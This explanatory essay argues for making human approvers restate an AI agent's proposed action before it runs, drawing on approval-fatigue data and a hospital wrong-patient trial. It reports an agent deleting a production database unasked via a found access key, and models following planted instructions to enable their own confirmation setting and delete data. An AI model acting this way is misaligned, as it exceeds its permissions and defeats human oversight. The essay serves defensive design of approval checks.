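# Requiring human approvers to restate an AI agent's proposed action

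## Human approval of AI agents and why one click stops being a check

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or making payments. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works towards a goal by choosing a step, taking it, looking at the result and choosing the next one, sometimes dozens of times in a row. Agents are useful because nobody has to write out these steps beforehand, but this also worries people because some of the steps will be wrong, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

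Many makers of agents deal with this by having the agent stop before certain actions and wait for a person to allow or refuse them. The agent's request is called an approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the approver. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found approval prompts in 15. The approver is usually the same person who set the task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that this person then has two jobs, getting the work done and supervising how the agent does it. The two jobs conflict because every pause for supervision delays the work.

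### What the approver sees

Suppose an office worker tells an agent to send the monthly sales report to John. The agent finds the file and an address, drafts a message, and stops. The screen shows a line like this sample from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building such systems: "Send an email to john@example.com with the attached report". The worker can click one of three buttons to approve the action, reject it or change its details. A coloured mark shows how hard the action would be to undo, and the worker can open a panel to read the agent's reasons. The agent waits until the worker responds.

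Almost all the important details here are in the address and the attachment. To check the address, the worker has to read it, remember which John the report is for, and compare the two, but the prompt only requires pressing a button. This one-click approval is a weak check because the press is the same whether the address is right or wrong, and whether or not the worker has looked at it.

Many real prompts show less than this one. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's connections to outside services, and the general-purpose agent Manus in its default setting, show little more than a request to allow the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, shows the raw command, which a programmer can judge but most other people can't. Some products show more detail, such as a line-by-line preview of changes to a file, but mostly for file edits and whole plans. The everyday prompt about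 a single command gives the approver the least information. The most common set of responses is allow, deny, and a choice that the software remembers for the rest of the session or permanently. A few products let the approver edit the action or attach a comment. None of the response formats that Wang and colleagues list has the approver reproduce any part of the action.

Even a full prompt can lack the information an approver needs, which "may not be located in the action" (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). To recognize that john@example.com is the wrong John, the worker has to compare the address with their own idea of who should get the report.

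How often prompts appear depends on the product. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that its coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a fenced-off part of the computer, but must ask before acting outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists triggers that include blocked network requests, edits to files outside the permitted folders and visits to a new website. Wang and colleagues estimate that in a product that asks about each command, one instruction to tidy up a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts.

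### Slips, mistakes and repetition

Suppose the report should go to John in finance, but the agent has picked the address of another John, who works for a customer. A worker who knows where the report belongs but presses the button without noticing the address has made a slip, which is an error of execution or attention by someone whose intention was right. Picking the wrong item from a list is also a slip. A worker who believes that customers may see the sales figures, and means to send them to this John, has made a mistake, which is an error of judgement or knowledge in which the person intends the wrong thing. Looking more closely at the address would prevent the slip but not the mistake.

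Approvers have many chances to miss an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent searched the cluster's jobs and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to somebody else. An approver would have had to notice that the name was close to the right one but not the same.

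Someone who knows the right name may still miss a wrong one, partly because of habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. People stop hearing a clock that ticks all day, and they stop noticing approval prompts in the same way when every one turns out to be harmless. Approval fatigue is the broader term for the decline in scrutiny as approval requests accumulate. Habituation contributes to it, as do tiredness, deadlines, and the understandable thought that the agent has been right so far.

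If one request in 200 is harmful and reading each one properly takes ten seconds (both numbers are made up), a diligent approver reads for more than half an hour to find one bad action. A careless approver saves almost all of that time and gets the same result on 199 of the 200 requests. The difference doesn't show until the harmful request arrives, and perhaps not even then, if the damage takes a week to surface. Even approvers who aren't lazy may stop reading, because in their experience it makes no difference.

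Mitchell and colleagues connect this with dual-process theory, which holds that people decide either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately. People make routine decisions the quick way and do not easily switch in the middle of a task. Automation bias makes this worse by leading people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. So does anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An ordinary approval prompt always shows the agent's choice first.

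### How people handle agent prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) gives the latest published approval rate, with users approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic had reported 93% earlier in the year. It interprets the newer figure as a sign that many users click by reflex.

The approval rate alone doesn't show that. If 30 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, an approver who reads everything and refuses exactly those 30 has an approval rate of 97%, and so does one who refuses 30 at random and lets about 29 of the harmful ones through. Anthropic concedes that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, careful review would also produce a high approval rate. The same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they are clearly able to say no. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so that figure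 doesn't measure how often they catch dangers.

Anthropic has published a measurement of how often human approvers refuse harmful actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

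The fall from 17% to 5% is what approval fatigue would produce, but Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous command was random, so testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest in other ways. The starting point is at least as striking, because fatigue within the session cannot explain why more than four in five testers approved the command before many prompts had piled up. Perhaps they brought the habit from their ordinary work, or perhaps they cared less because the code was not theirs, although they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it was announcing that an automated check would replace these prompts by default on several of its plans from 14 August. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison wanted more independent confirmation of another claim in the announcement, about resistance to attacks hidden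 in the material that an agent reads. But he agreed about the prompts, writing in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that "Confirmation fatigue is real" (Willison, 2026).

People catch far more dangerous commands when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew that the game was testing them. The average player missed a third of the threats, but the miss rate for the most obviously destructive commands was 11.7%. In Anthropic's study, the miss rate for the dangerous command was 86.4%. A game on a personal blog and a paid coding study differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap is very large and suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous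 command if they are looking for one. In another simulation, Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who answered a prompt for each action approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose several answers). Some 33.6% also said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all much alike: "So after that,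 I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

In the survey, 76.6% said that they still look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they did not expect. Nearly a third check which file the request names. These people seem to save their attention for requests that look likely to do harm. This is sensible as long as harmful requests look different from harmless ones, but the near-match in the story of the cancelled job would not have looked different.

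All of this is self-reported by volunteers recruited through professional contacts, social media and online forums. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the 13.6%. Either the two groups differ a great deal or people overrate their vigilance, and the second seems more likely. Both studies also concern software work. Someone who approves three supplier payments a day gets far less practice at ignoring prompts than a programmer does, and may stay more attentive.

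Salerno and colleagues suggest that actions which are hard to reverse could require additional confirmation. Products have mostly reduced the number of prompts instead. The most common method in Wang and colleagues' review is a remembered "always allow", which they also rate worst for security over time because each click permanently expands what the agent may do without asking. A sandbox removes prompts for whatever happens inside it, and they cite Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction. Other products ask once for a whole plan or session, or offer a mode that skips approval. Researchers have built a system that estimates the risk of each action and asks only about the dangerous ones, but none of the 21 products reviewed had adopted it. Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compares commercial agents with the research literature and finds that the usual alternative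 to asking the user is review by a second AI model, which users may have little or no control over.

Showing approvers fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but they can still approve each remaining prompt with the same click whether or not they have read it.

### The proposal and its costs

Under a restatement requirement, an action runs only after the approver has typed, spoken or selected its key field. The key field is the part of the action that the approver must restate, such as the recipient of an email, the amount of a payment or the name of the database that the agent is about to delete. The correct response varies with the action, so the approver cannot get through the next prompt with a habit learned on the last fifty. In the sales report example, the worker would have to enter the recipient's name before the email could be sent, and would hopefully notice that it belongs to the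 wrong John.

Requiring restatement also has three drawbacks. First, restating takes longer than clicking, and agents ask for approval often. Second, it can become rote, with the approver repeating the right words without thinking about their meaning, such as copying an address letter by letter without considering whose it is. Third, it can cause dropout, in which the approver switches to automatic approval, works around the requirement or abandons the task. Someone who switches the prompts off supervises the agent less than someone who clicks through them and occasionally reads one.

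## How a restatement requirement works when typed, spoken or selected

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clear an online shop's test database, orders-staging, which holds invented orders for trying out new code. The usual way to clear it is to delete it and create an empty one. The shop's real orders are in orders-prod ("prod" is short for production). The agent mixes up the two and proposes to delete orders-prod.

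With one-click approval, the programmer can let this happen by pressing a button. Under a restatement requirement, the software that runs the agent goes through a longer procedure:

1. It picks the key field. The designers have usually decided this beforehand for each type of action, and for deleting a database they have chosen the name.
2. It displays the proposed action, "Delete database orders-prod", with whatever else would help the programmer judge it, such as the database's size and when somebody last used it.
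3. It waits for the programmer to type, say or select a name.
4. It compares this answer with the name in the command that is waiting to run.
5. If the two names match, it runs the command. Otherwise it refuses.

Ordinary program code should pick the field and make the comparison. If the agent picked the field, it could ask for something uninformative, such as the region where the database is stored. An AI model making the comparison might accept "the orders one" as close enough. *Never the Number* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose answers people take as fact, gives the general rule that a component that can make things up may influence which action the system proposes, but "may never influence which action is executed".

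The answer also has to come from a person, which many tools don't ensure. Agents often reach outside tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 90% of the destructive tools in the protocol's official registry have no confirmation step of their own. Most of the rest have a setting such as "confirm" that the agent can switch on itself. The researchers gave several AI models text containing planted instructions to delete an extra note. The models switched on the setting and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts, although the setting was mentioned only in the tool's own description and not in the planted text. A box for the database's name would be no better if the agent could fill it in, because the agent would enter orders-prod and get a match every time.

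### What a match proves

If the programmer types orders-prod, that shows somebody read the key field and reproduced it. The software can't check whether orders-prod is the right database to delete, because the only name it can compare the answer with came from the agent.

So when the programmer copies a visible name, the software can't catch the agent's error, and the programmer has to notice while typing "prod" that this isn't the test database. Restating the name makes this more likely because it is hard to type a word without looking at it. But it won't help a programmer who wrongly believes that orders-prod is the test database, since that is a mistake and not a slip.

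A mismatch can be more informative. Suppose the programmer skims the prompt, assumes it names the test database, and types orders-staging. The software refuses, so the production database isn't deleted. But if it then displays "Incorrect, please type orders-prod", the programmer may assume they made a typing error and enter the production name without noticing the misunderstanding. A safer design shows the two names side by side, points out that they differ, and cancels the action. The agent can then make a new proposal, which needs its own approval. The software shouldn't automatically switch the command to orders-staging, because the programmer may have misread the prompt, mistyped the name or actually wanted to delete that database.

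When an approver types a name, the check can harmlessly ignore capital letters and stray spaces if no two names differ only in those. Accepting only the beginning of a name is riskier. *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026) describes a customer of the cloud hosting company Railway who, in August 2026, wanted to delete a leftover storage volume called postgres-volume-R-MM from a project whose live data were in postgres-volume. A check that accepted the first 15 characters would have treated the two names as the same.

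### Which field, and how much of it

The key field should be one that the approver can recognise and that would be different if the action were wrong. Commands often don't contain such a field. DigitalOcean's *How to Detach and Delete Volumes* includes sample code that deletes a volume by an identifier beginning with 7724db7c. Approvers won't know which volume that is, so they could retype the identifier without noticing that it was the wrong one. The software has to look up the volume's name and have the approver restate that instead. It should get the name from the hosting company's records and not from the agent, which may be wrong about what the identifier refers to.

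Even a good key field covers only part of the action. If the agent had picked the right database but the wrong operation, the programmer would type orders-staging, get a match and lose the database's contents. The prompt therefore has to show more than the approver restates. Course slides from UT Austin on authorising agents recommend showing an action's targets, values, timing and preconditions, and add that "Approve deployment" is not enough. Restating all of this would take far too long for most actions, so designers have to guess where the serious errors will be. For a payment, they might ask for the recipient and the amount. For an action that touches 400 files, they could ask for the folder and the number of files, since a surprisingly high number is often the first sign that something is wrong.

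A long file path is easy to copy in chunks without reading, and the part that distinguishes it from other paths may be a single word in the middle. The software could require only that part, which in the example would be "prod". This takes less time and draws attention to the right place. But a programmer who works on production systems all day would type "prod" so often that it would soon become as automatic as a click.

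### Copying and recalling

In the simplest variant, visible copying, the name stays on the screen while the programmer types it into a box. This requires very little of the programmer, who can copy the name a few letters at a time.

Pasting is easier still, because an approver can copy the name into the box without reading it. A match then no longer proves even that they perceived the name. Designers can block pasting. Linux Handbook reports that GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, does this when a user deletes a project, and explains that the typing is meant to give people time to think. But people who dislike the block enough can get around it. *GitHub Repo Delete Name Copy* (NullDev, 2023) provides a short browser script that fills in GitHub's box automatically. An agent that controls the approver's browser could presumably do the same.

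Recalling the name is more demanding than copying it. The software shows "Delete database orders-prod" until the programmer presses a button to continue, then hides the text and prompts for the name. The programmer can no longer copy it a few letters at a time, or paste it unless they copied it before it disappeared. A programmer who pressed the button without reading won't know what to type. If they only skimmed the text, they may type the name they expected to see, orders-staging in this example, and the mismatch exposes the error.

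Recall still doesn't require understanding. People can remember a name for a few seconds, as they do a phone number, without thinking about what it refers to. Recall also works badly for long or random strings, which even careful readers forget. Designers can let the approver look again, but if that is quick and without penalty, recall becomes a slower kind of copying.

### Selecting among decoys

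Instead of typing the name, the programmer could select it from a list that also contains decoys, which are wrong options that the software adds. This is quicker, especially on a phone, and avoids spelling errors, but an approver who picks at random among *k* options passes with probability 1/*k*. With four options, a quarter of such guesses would let the agent delete orders-prod.

Further attempts raise the chance of passing by guessing. If the list stays the same and the approver avoids options that have already failed, the chance of passing within *r* attempts is *r*/*k*, or 75% for three attempts at four options. If the software draws a new list each time, the chance is 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*r*, or about 58% for the same numbers. Cancelling the action after one wrong answer keeps the chance at 25%.

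These formulas apply to an approver who has read nothing and has no clues. If the prompt stays visible next to the list, the approver can find the option that looks the same and will nearly always pass. Selection is therefore a much better test if the software hides the prompt first, as it does for recall.

The decoys also have to be plausible. If a programmer who skimmed the prompt remembers only the word "orders", and the list contains orders-prod, billing-archive, customers-eu and images, only one option fits, and the programmer can select it without having noticed "prod". If the list also contains orders-staging, the programmer has to know which of the two the agent named, and someone who assumed it was the test database will choose wrongly and stop the deletion. The software can find such decoys by looking for real databases with similar names. Invented names, such as orders-prod-2,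 are easy for regular users to rule out. Decoys can also be too similar. If the names differed by only one character, careful approvers would make mistakes, and they might then blame the requirement and look for a way to turn it off.

### Speaking

In the spoken variant, the programmer says "delete orders prod" and speech-recognition software turns this into text. Speaking prevents pasting and leaves the approver's hands free, but it is awkward in a shared office. It suits this example because "prod" and "staging" sound nothing alike. Some other key fields, such as an account number or a name like db-7f3a, would be hard or tedious to say aloud.

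Spoken restatements can't be compared as strictly as typed ones because speech recognition makes errors. The software will have to treat "orders prod" and "orders-prod" as the same, and it may receive something like "orders broad". Setting the recogniser to favour the expected name when sounds are unclear would reduce false refusals, but it would also make the check most lenient when the expected name is the one the agent proposed. For example, a programmer who mumbled "orders" and trailed off could get a match for orders-prod.

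It would be safer to give the recogniser the names of all the shop's databases without indicating which one the agent proposed. If two names fit the sound about equally well, the software can ask the programmer to repeat the name or type it. It should also display the name it recognised, so that a refusal caused by poor recognition doesn't look like a disagreement about the database. After several false refusals, people may stop taking real ones seriously.

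### Blind entry

Unlike all the variants so far, blind entry makes the approver answer before seeing the agent's choice. The software displays "The agent wants to delete a database. Which one should it be?" without naming the agent's choice. The programmer, who wants to clear the test database, types orders-staging. The software compares this with the agent's choice, orders-prod, finds a mismatch and stops.

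In this case the programmer answered from an independent expectation, which is what the approver already believes the action should be before reading the agent's proposal. The software then had two names from separate sources and could compare them itself, so the programmer didn't have to notice any difference. Blind entry also avoids anchoring, because the approver answers before seeing the agent's choice. Hospitals use a related check when they make doctors re-enter a patient's identity before ordering treatment.

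A match is also stronger evidence here, because the agent and the approver arrived at the same name separately. Both can still be wrong for the same reason: if the programmer believes that orders-prod is the test database, and the agent has taken that error from the programmer's notes, blind entry will let the deletion through.

The main limitation is that approvers often have no independent expectation. People use agents partly to avoid making every choice themselves. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon can't name the flight number in advance, though they do know the destination, the dates and roughly what they want to pay. So blind entry needs a key field whose value the approver has already decided, and agents make many choices that nobody has decided in advance. A programmer may also know which database they want without knowing its exact name. Choosing from a list of the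 shop's databases solves this, but gives anyone who guesses a 1/*k* chance of being right.

The software must also keep the agent's choice out of sight. Agents usually describe what they're doing as they work, and if a line further up the screen reads "I'll now remove orders-prod", the programmer can copy the name from there, so the entry is no longer blind.

Finally, the approver needs a way to answer "none". In April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor reportedly deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company hosting the data. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It had decided that this was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Asking the user which database to delete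 would have usefully surprised them, but a list of only databases would have nudged them towards choosing one.

### Typing a name before deleting it

Tools for programmers commonly require users to copy text shown on the screen. GitHub's *Deleting a repository* has users click a button labelled "I have read and understand these effects" and then type the name of the repository (a project's collection of files). GitHub says the typing is to verify "that you're deleting the correct repository". Clicking the button is an ordinary one-click approval, but typing the name at least requires the user to reproduce something from the screen.

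GitHub's typed confirmation is a good precedent for the mechanism but a weaker one for how it would affect agents' errors. Before the box appears, a GitHub user has found the repository, opened its settings and scrolled to the section for dangerous actions. They chose the target themselves, and typing its name gives them another chance to notice that they are on the wrong page. When an agent chooses the target, the approver may not have thought about the name until the prompt appears.

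Some typed confirmations aren't restatements. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses both kinds. On its website, users who want to delete a storage container, called a bucket, must enter the bucket's name, according to AWS's *Deleting a general purpose bucket*. To delete a database, they enter "delete me", according to *Deleting a DB instance*. Because that phrase is the same for every database, a programmer who typed it to delete orders-staging can later type it to delete orders-prod without looking at the name. The fixed phrase prevents accidental clicks and makes clear that the action is a deletion, but it doesn't test whether the user knows which database they are deleting.

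Design researchers use the word "friction" for features that deliberately interrupt an interaction. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) reviewed 24 papers on such features and sorted the features by what they make people do, such as waiting, inspecting or contributing information. Retyping a fixed phrase works more like a short wait than a contribution, because it adds no information about the action. Experiments with computer dialogs have tested whether this kind of retyping keeps people's attention over time.

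A typed confirmation also protects only the interface that requires it. AWS has a command-line command that deletes a bucket and everything in it without asking for confirmation. That made some sense when people wrote these commands, because they had to type the bucket's name anyway, but when an agent writes the command, no person types the name.

The PocketOS deletion happened on such a side route. According to Abdelwahab, the agent found an access key on the user's computer and sent the deletion request straight to Railway's servers. Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but requests sent this way took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to direct requests. Requiring users to type the database's name on the website would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent never visited the website. A restatement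 requirement works only if the check is at a point that every deletion passes through.

### Typed confirmation in agent products

Developers who build their own agents often have to add the approval step themselves. Yao and colleagues found that none of the 16 agent-building toolkits they examined asks for approval of calls to outside tools by default, although seven have an option for it. Some ready-made confirmations ask only for a yes or no. According to AWS guidance, Amazon's service for building agents can pause before an action and send the action's name and values to the developer's application, which presents them for a yes or no. A sample program in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* asks "Delete anyway?" and accepts true or false.

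Model Context Protocol (2025) lets a tool request information from the user through a simple form that can include text fields. A database tool could therefore require a restatement by asking for the database's name and checking the answer before deleting anything. However, the program in which the user works with the agent has to display the form, and many such programs don't. Yao and colleagues found 168 destructive tools that ask the user by default in this way. When the question can't reach the user, only 38 block the action, while 100 fall back on a setting that the agent can switch on and 30 go ahead. The database company MongoDB's tool for agents appears to be of the last kind. In Glama's copy of its source code, the function that asks for confirmation returns "true" if it has no way to ask. If a restatement requirement relied on such a function and the form couldn't be displayed,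 the tool would delete orders-prod without asking the programmer to type anything.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, does have typed approval. The approver answers "y" or "yes" by default, but *Human in the Loop* shows how a developer can require the word "confirm" instead. Because this word is fixed, it has the same weakness as "delete me". A developer could write a check for the database's name, but the check in the published example receives only the approver's answer, so the developer would have to supply the correct name separately. The toolkit also has a trust feature, off by default, in which the answer "t" approves the current action and skips the prompt for that tool for the rest of the session. A programmer who typed "t" to approve deleting orders-staging would get no prompt when the agent went on to delete orders-prod.

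Railway comes closest to requiring a true restatement of an agent's action. Its own agent, which runs on the company's website, can prepare deletions but leaves them for the user to review. The customer with the leftover volume had the agent prepare the removal, then typed the volume's name into a window headed "Destructive Changes" and confirmed. An earlier customer had typed a fixed phrase at the same stage, "apply destructive changes", according to burrunjor, in *What is "apply changes"....?*. Railway seems to have since replaced the phrase with the name, which is an improvement. These remarks by two customers on a help forum don't show whether typing the name has ever stopped a wrong deletion.

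### Number matching and device pairing

Number matching resembles a restatement requirement and has a good record, but it serves a different purpose. Many organisations protect accounts by sending a request to the user's phone after someone enters the right password. The user presses "approve" to complete the login. An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger one request after another until the user approves one by accident or to make them stop. *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports from studies at Microsoft that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try.

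With number matching, the login screen shows a number (two digits in Microsoft's version) that the user must type into their phone. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that this works because approving a request requires access to the login screen. During an attack, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where the user can't see it. Flooding the phone with requests achieves little, since each has its own number. An attacker can still send the user the number and try to trick them into entering it, which is one reason CISA prefers stronger methods where they are available.

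So the number mainly proves that the person holding the phone can see the login screen. It has no meaning, and they don't have to read anything about the login to enter it. Someone approving an agent's action is normally looking at the right screen already. If the prompt for deleting orders-prod came with the number 47, the programmer could type it just as easily as they would for orders-staging.

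Microsoft found that number matching eliminated these attacks in live tests with customers when combined with a display of where the login came from and which application it was for. The display is the part that resembles showing an approver the details of an action, and the result doesn't separate its effect from that of the number. Weinert counts typing a personal PIN as a simple approval, no better than a click for this purpose, because the PIN doesn't depend on the request. The same is true of typing "confirm" or "delete me" to approve an agent's action. A code that appears only on a device the agent can't reach would help to prove that a person gave the approval, which a setting under the agent's control does not.

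Connecting two devices, such as a phone and a headset, involves a similar problem. Both devices can derive a short code from their connection, and if the codes differ, somebody may be intercepting it. Uzun, Karvonen and Asokan (2007), in *Usability Analysis of Secure Pairing Methods*, compared asking people to confirm, select or copy these codes. To confirm, the user compares the codes and presses a button if they match, which is close to one-click approval. To select, the user picks the matching code from several. To copy, the user types one device's code into the other.

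Copying a code between two devices is a stronger check than copying a name from an agent's proposal. The second device has its own code to compare with what the user types, so it can detect a difference that the user missed. When the programmer copies orders-prod from a prompt into the box below it, both names come from the agent, so they match even if the proposal is wrong. Only blind entry lets the software compare the proposal with a second source, the programmer's own idea of which database to delete.

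## Catching a wrong target, as tested in hospital ordering

The closest randomised comparison of clicking with restating comes from hospitals. Doctors there order drugs, scans and blood tests by filling in an order screen in a patient's electronic record, and sometimes they have the wrong record open. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, mention a newborn who was ordered psychiatric drugs because someone mistook his record for his mother's. Like the deletion of orders-prod, the order was a valid action aimed at the wrong target.

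Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested two prompts meant to prevent orders for the wrong patient between December 2010 and June 2011. They randomly assigned 4,028 providers (doctors and other staff who place orders) to one of the prompts or to none. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes what each group saw. When providers in the click group opened the order screen, they saw the patient's name, gender and age and clicked once to confirm them. Those in the re-entry group had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could use the order screen. The control group went straight to the order screen.

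The click is close to one-click approval of an agent's action. Re-entry is a restatement requirement whose key field is the patient's identity.

### Counting orders for the wrong patient

Hospitals can't measure wrong-patient orders well by asking staff to report them. According to Columbia University, voluntary reports had suggested about nine per hospital per year. Adelman and colleagues instead searched the ordering system's records for a pattern they call retract-and-reorder, in which a provider places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and within another 10 minutes places the same order for a different patient. For example, a doctor orders a chest X-ray for one patient at 10:00, cancels it at 10:03 and orders it for the patient in the next bed at 10:05.

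To check the measure, the researchers phoned providers soon after such events. In 170 of 223 cases the provider had ordered for the wrong patient, so the measure's positive predictive value, the share of flagged events that are real errors, was 76.2%. The other events were mostly coincidences. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who cancels a duplicate order and then orders the same thing for someone else. Adelman and colleagues used the measure to estimate that providers in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or about 58 per 100,000 orders. One provider in six did so at least once.

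The measure counts only errors that providers notice and correct themselves. It misses orders that go through to the wrong patient unnoticed, which are the ones that do harm. Spector and colleagues defend the use of near misses on the grounds that they have the same causes as harmful errors and are up to 100 times as common. This is plausible, but a prompt could lower the count without helping any patient. The doctor might catch an error at the prompt that they would have caught minutes later anyway. Or typing the initials might make the doctor too sure of the patient to look again, so that they retract fewer wrong orders. Neither seems likely to explain a large effect, but the count alone can't rule them out.

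### Clicking against re-entering

The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions. Compared with no prompt, retract-and-reorder events were about 16% less common with the click (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98) and about 40% less common with re-entry (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.71). The events were rare enough that these odds ratios approximate the ratios of event rates.

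Most agent products already have a click, so the more useful comparison is between the two prompts. The re-entry group had about 29% fewer events than the click group (0.60 / 0.84 = 0.71). The two confidence intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The real effect on errors may be larger than these figures. About 24 of every 100 flagged events in the control group may have been coincidences, which no identity check could have prevented. Re-entry cut the 100 events to 60. If 24 of those were also coincidences, real errors fell from 76 to 36, or by just over half. The same calculation for the click gives a fall of about a fifth. This assumes that coincidences were as common in the trial as in the phone interviews and that neither prompt affected them.

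Even on this more favorable reading, nearly half of the errors got past re-entry. The order screen opened only after a correct entry, so these providers presumably typed the wrong patient's initials, gender and age. Some may have copied the details from the open record without thinking about whose they were.

Providers in the trial also saw far fewer prompts than agents produce. They averaged 224 sessions each over up to seven months, or roughly one a day, although some must have had many more. A programmer can get 224 prompts from an agent in a few days.

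### A pilot in the Bronx and a pause without typing

Two later studies, both in emergency departments, have weaker designs because they compare error rates before and after a change, without a control group. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and Perlstein, 2016) describes an eight-week pilot at St. Barnabas Hospital in the Bronx. Clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth before ordering. They could try again after one wrong answer, in case they had mistyped, but the system did not let them continue after a second.

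Near misses fell 35%, from 6.125 to 4 a week. The department had 32 in eight weeks, compared with 49 expected at the old rate, and chance could explain some of the difference. Its share of all near misses in the health system also fell, from 37% to 19%. If both figures are accurate, near misses elsewhere must have risen by more than half, so something besides the prompt was probably changing too. The pilot's result is consistent with the randomised trial's but adds little evidence that re-entry works.

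It's more useful for its practical details. Re-entry added 6.2 seconds to each session at first and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who were used to it. In Adelman's trial it added 6.6 seconds. During testing, some clinicians got no prompt, and others who had misidentified a patient could not order anything for that patient for the rest of the visit. The hospital fixed both faults, but the lock-out could have been worse than the error the prompt was meant to prevent. Cancelling an agent's action after a mismatch is safer if the approver can start again immediately.

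Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a prompt that required no typing. At five emergency departments in New York City, doctors had to confirm the patient's identity in a box they couldn't close for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, and two years later they were still about 25% below the starting rate.

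According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, the check took 2.1 minutes per shift, or 1.5 hours of physician time for each error averted. The physicians usually took longer than the required 2.5 seconds. Whether averting an error is worth 1.5 hours depends on the error, because the wrong drug can kill a patient while an unnecessary blood test is a nuisance. Only 21% of the retracted orders were for medications, while 41% were for diagnostic procedures, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

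Re-entry probably takes about as much of providers' time, roughly two hours for each near miss avoided. This estimate is based on 6.6 seconds of re-entry and about 3.6 orders per session, a rate of 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, and a 40% reduction in that rate.

In Green's study, a pause with nothing to type did nearly as well as re-entry and apparently better than Adelman's prompt, which a provider could dismiss at once with a click. Some of the benefit of re-entry may therefore come from the delay rather than the restating. The hospitals and designs differ too much to be sure. A fair test would compare delay with typing in one experiment, as researchers have done with computer dialogs.

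### Why re-entry catches these errors

Spector and colleagues report that, in the phone interviews, interruptions accounted for 80.6% of wrong-patient orders. Clicking on an adjacent name in a list, once assumed to be the main cause, accounted for only 10.6%. For example, a doctor decides on an order for one patient, a nurse asks about another, and the doctor opens the second patient's record to answer. The doctor then resumes the original order without reopening the first patient's record.

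In these slips, the doctor knows who the order is for but has lost track of which record is open. Having to enter the patient's identity makes the doctor think about who the patient is before the order goes through. If they enter it from memory, it doesn't match the open record and the software refuses it. If they look at the record to find the patient's age, they see someone else's name.

The second route may account for most of the errors caught. Clinicians in the Bronx told Lombardi and colleagues that the prompt made them aware of the wrong patient before they had typed anything, and that they then cancelled and opened the right record. In Green's study, doctors backed out of about 1 in 200 ordering sessions because they had selected the wrong patient. These sessions are useful evidence because counting them doesn't depend on anyone retracting an order later. Some of the doctors might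 have noticed the mistake without the prompt.

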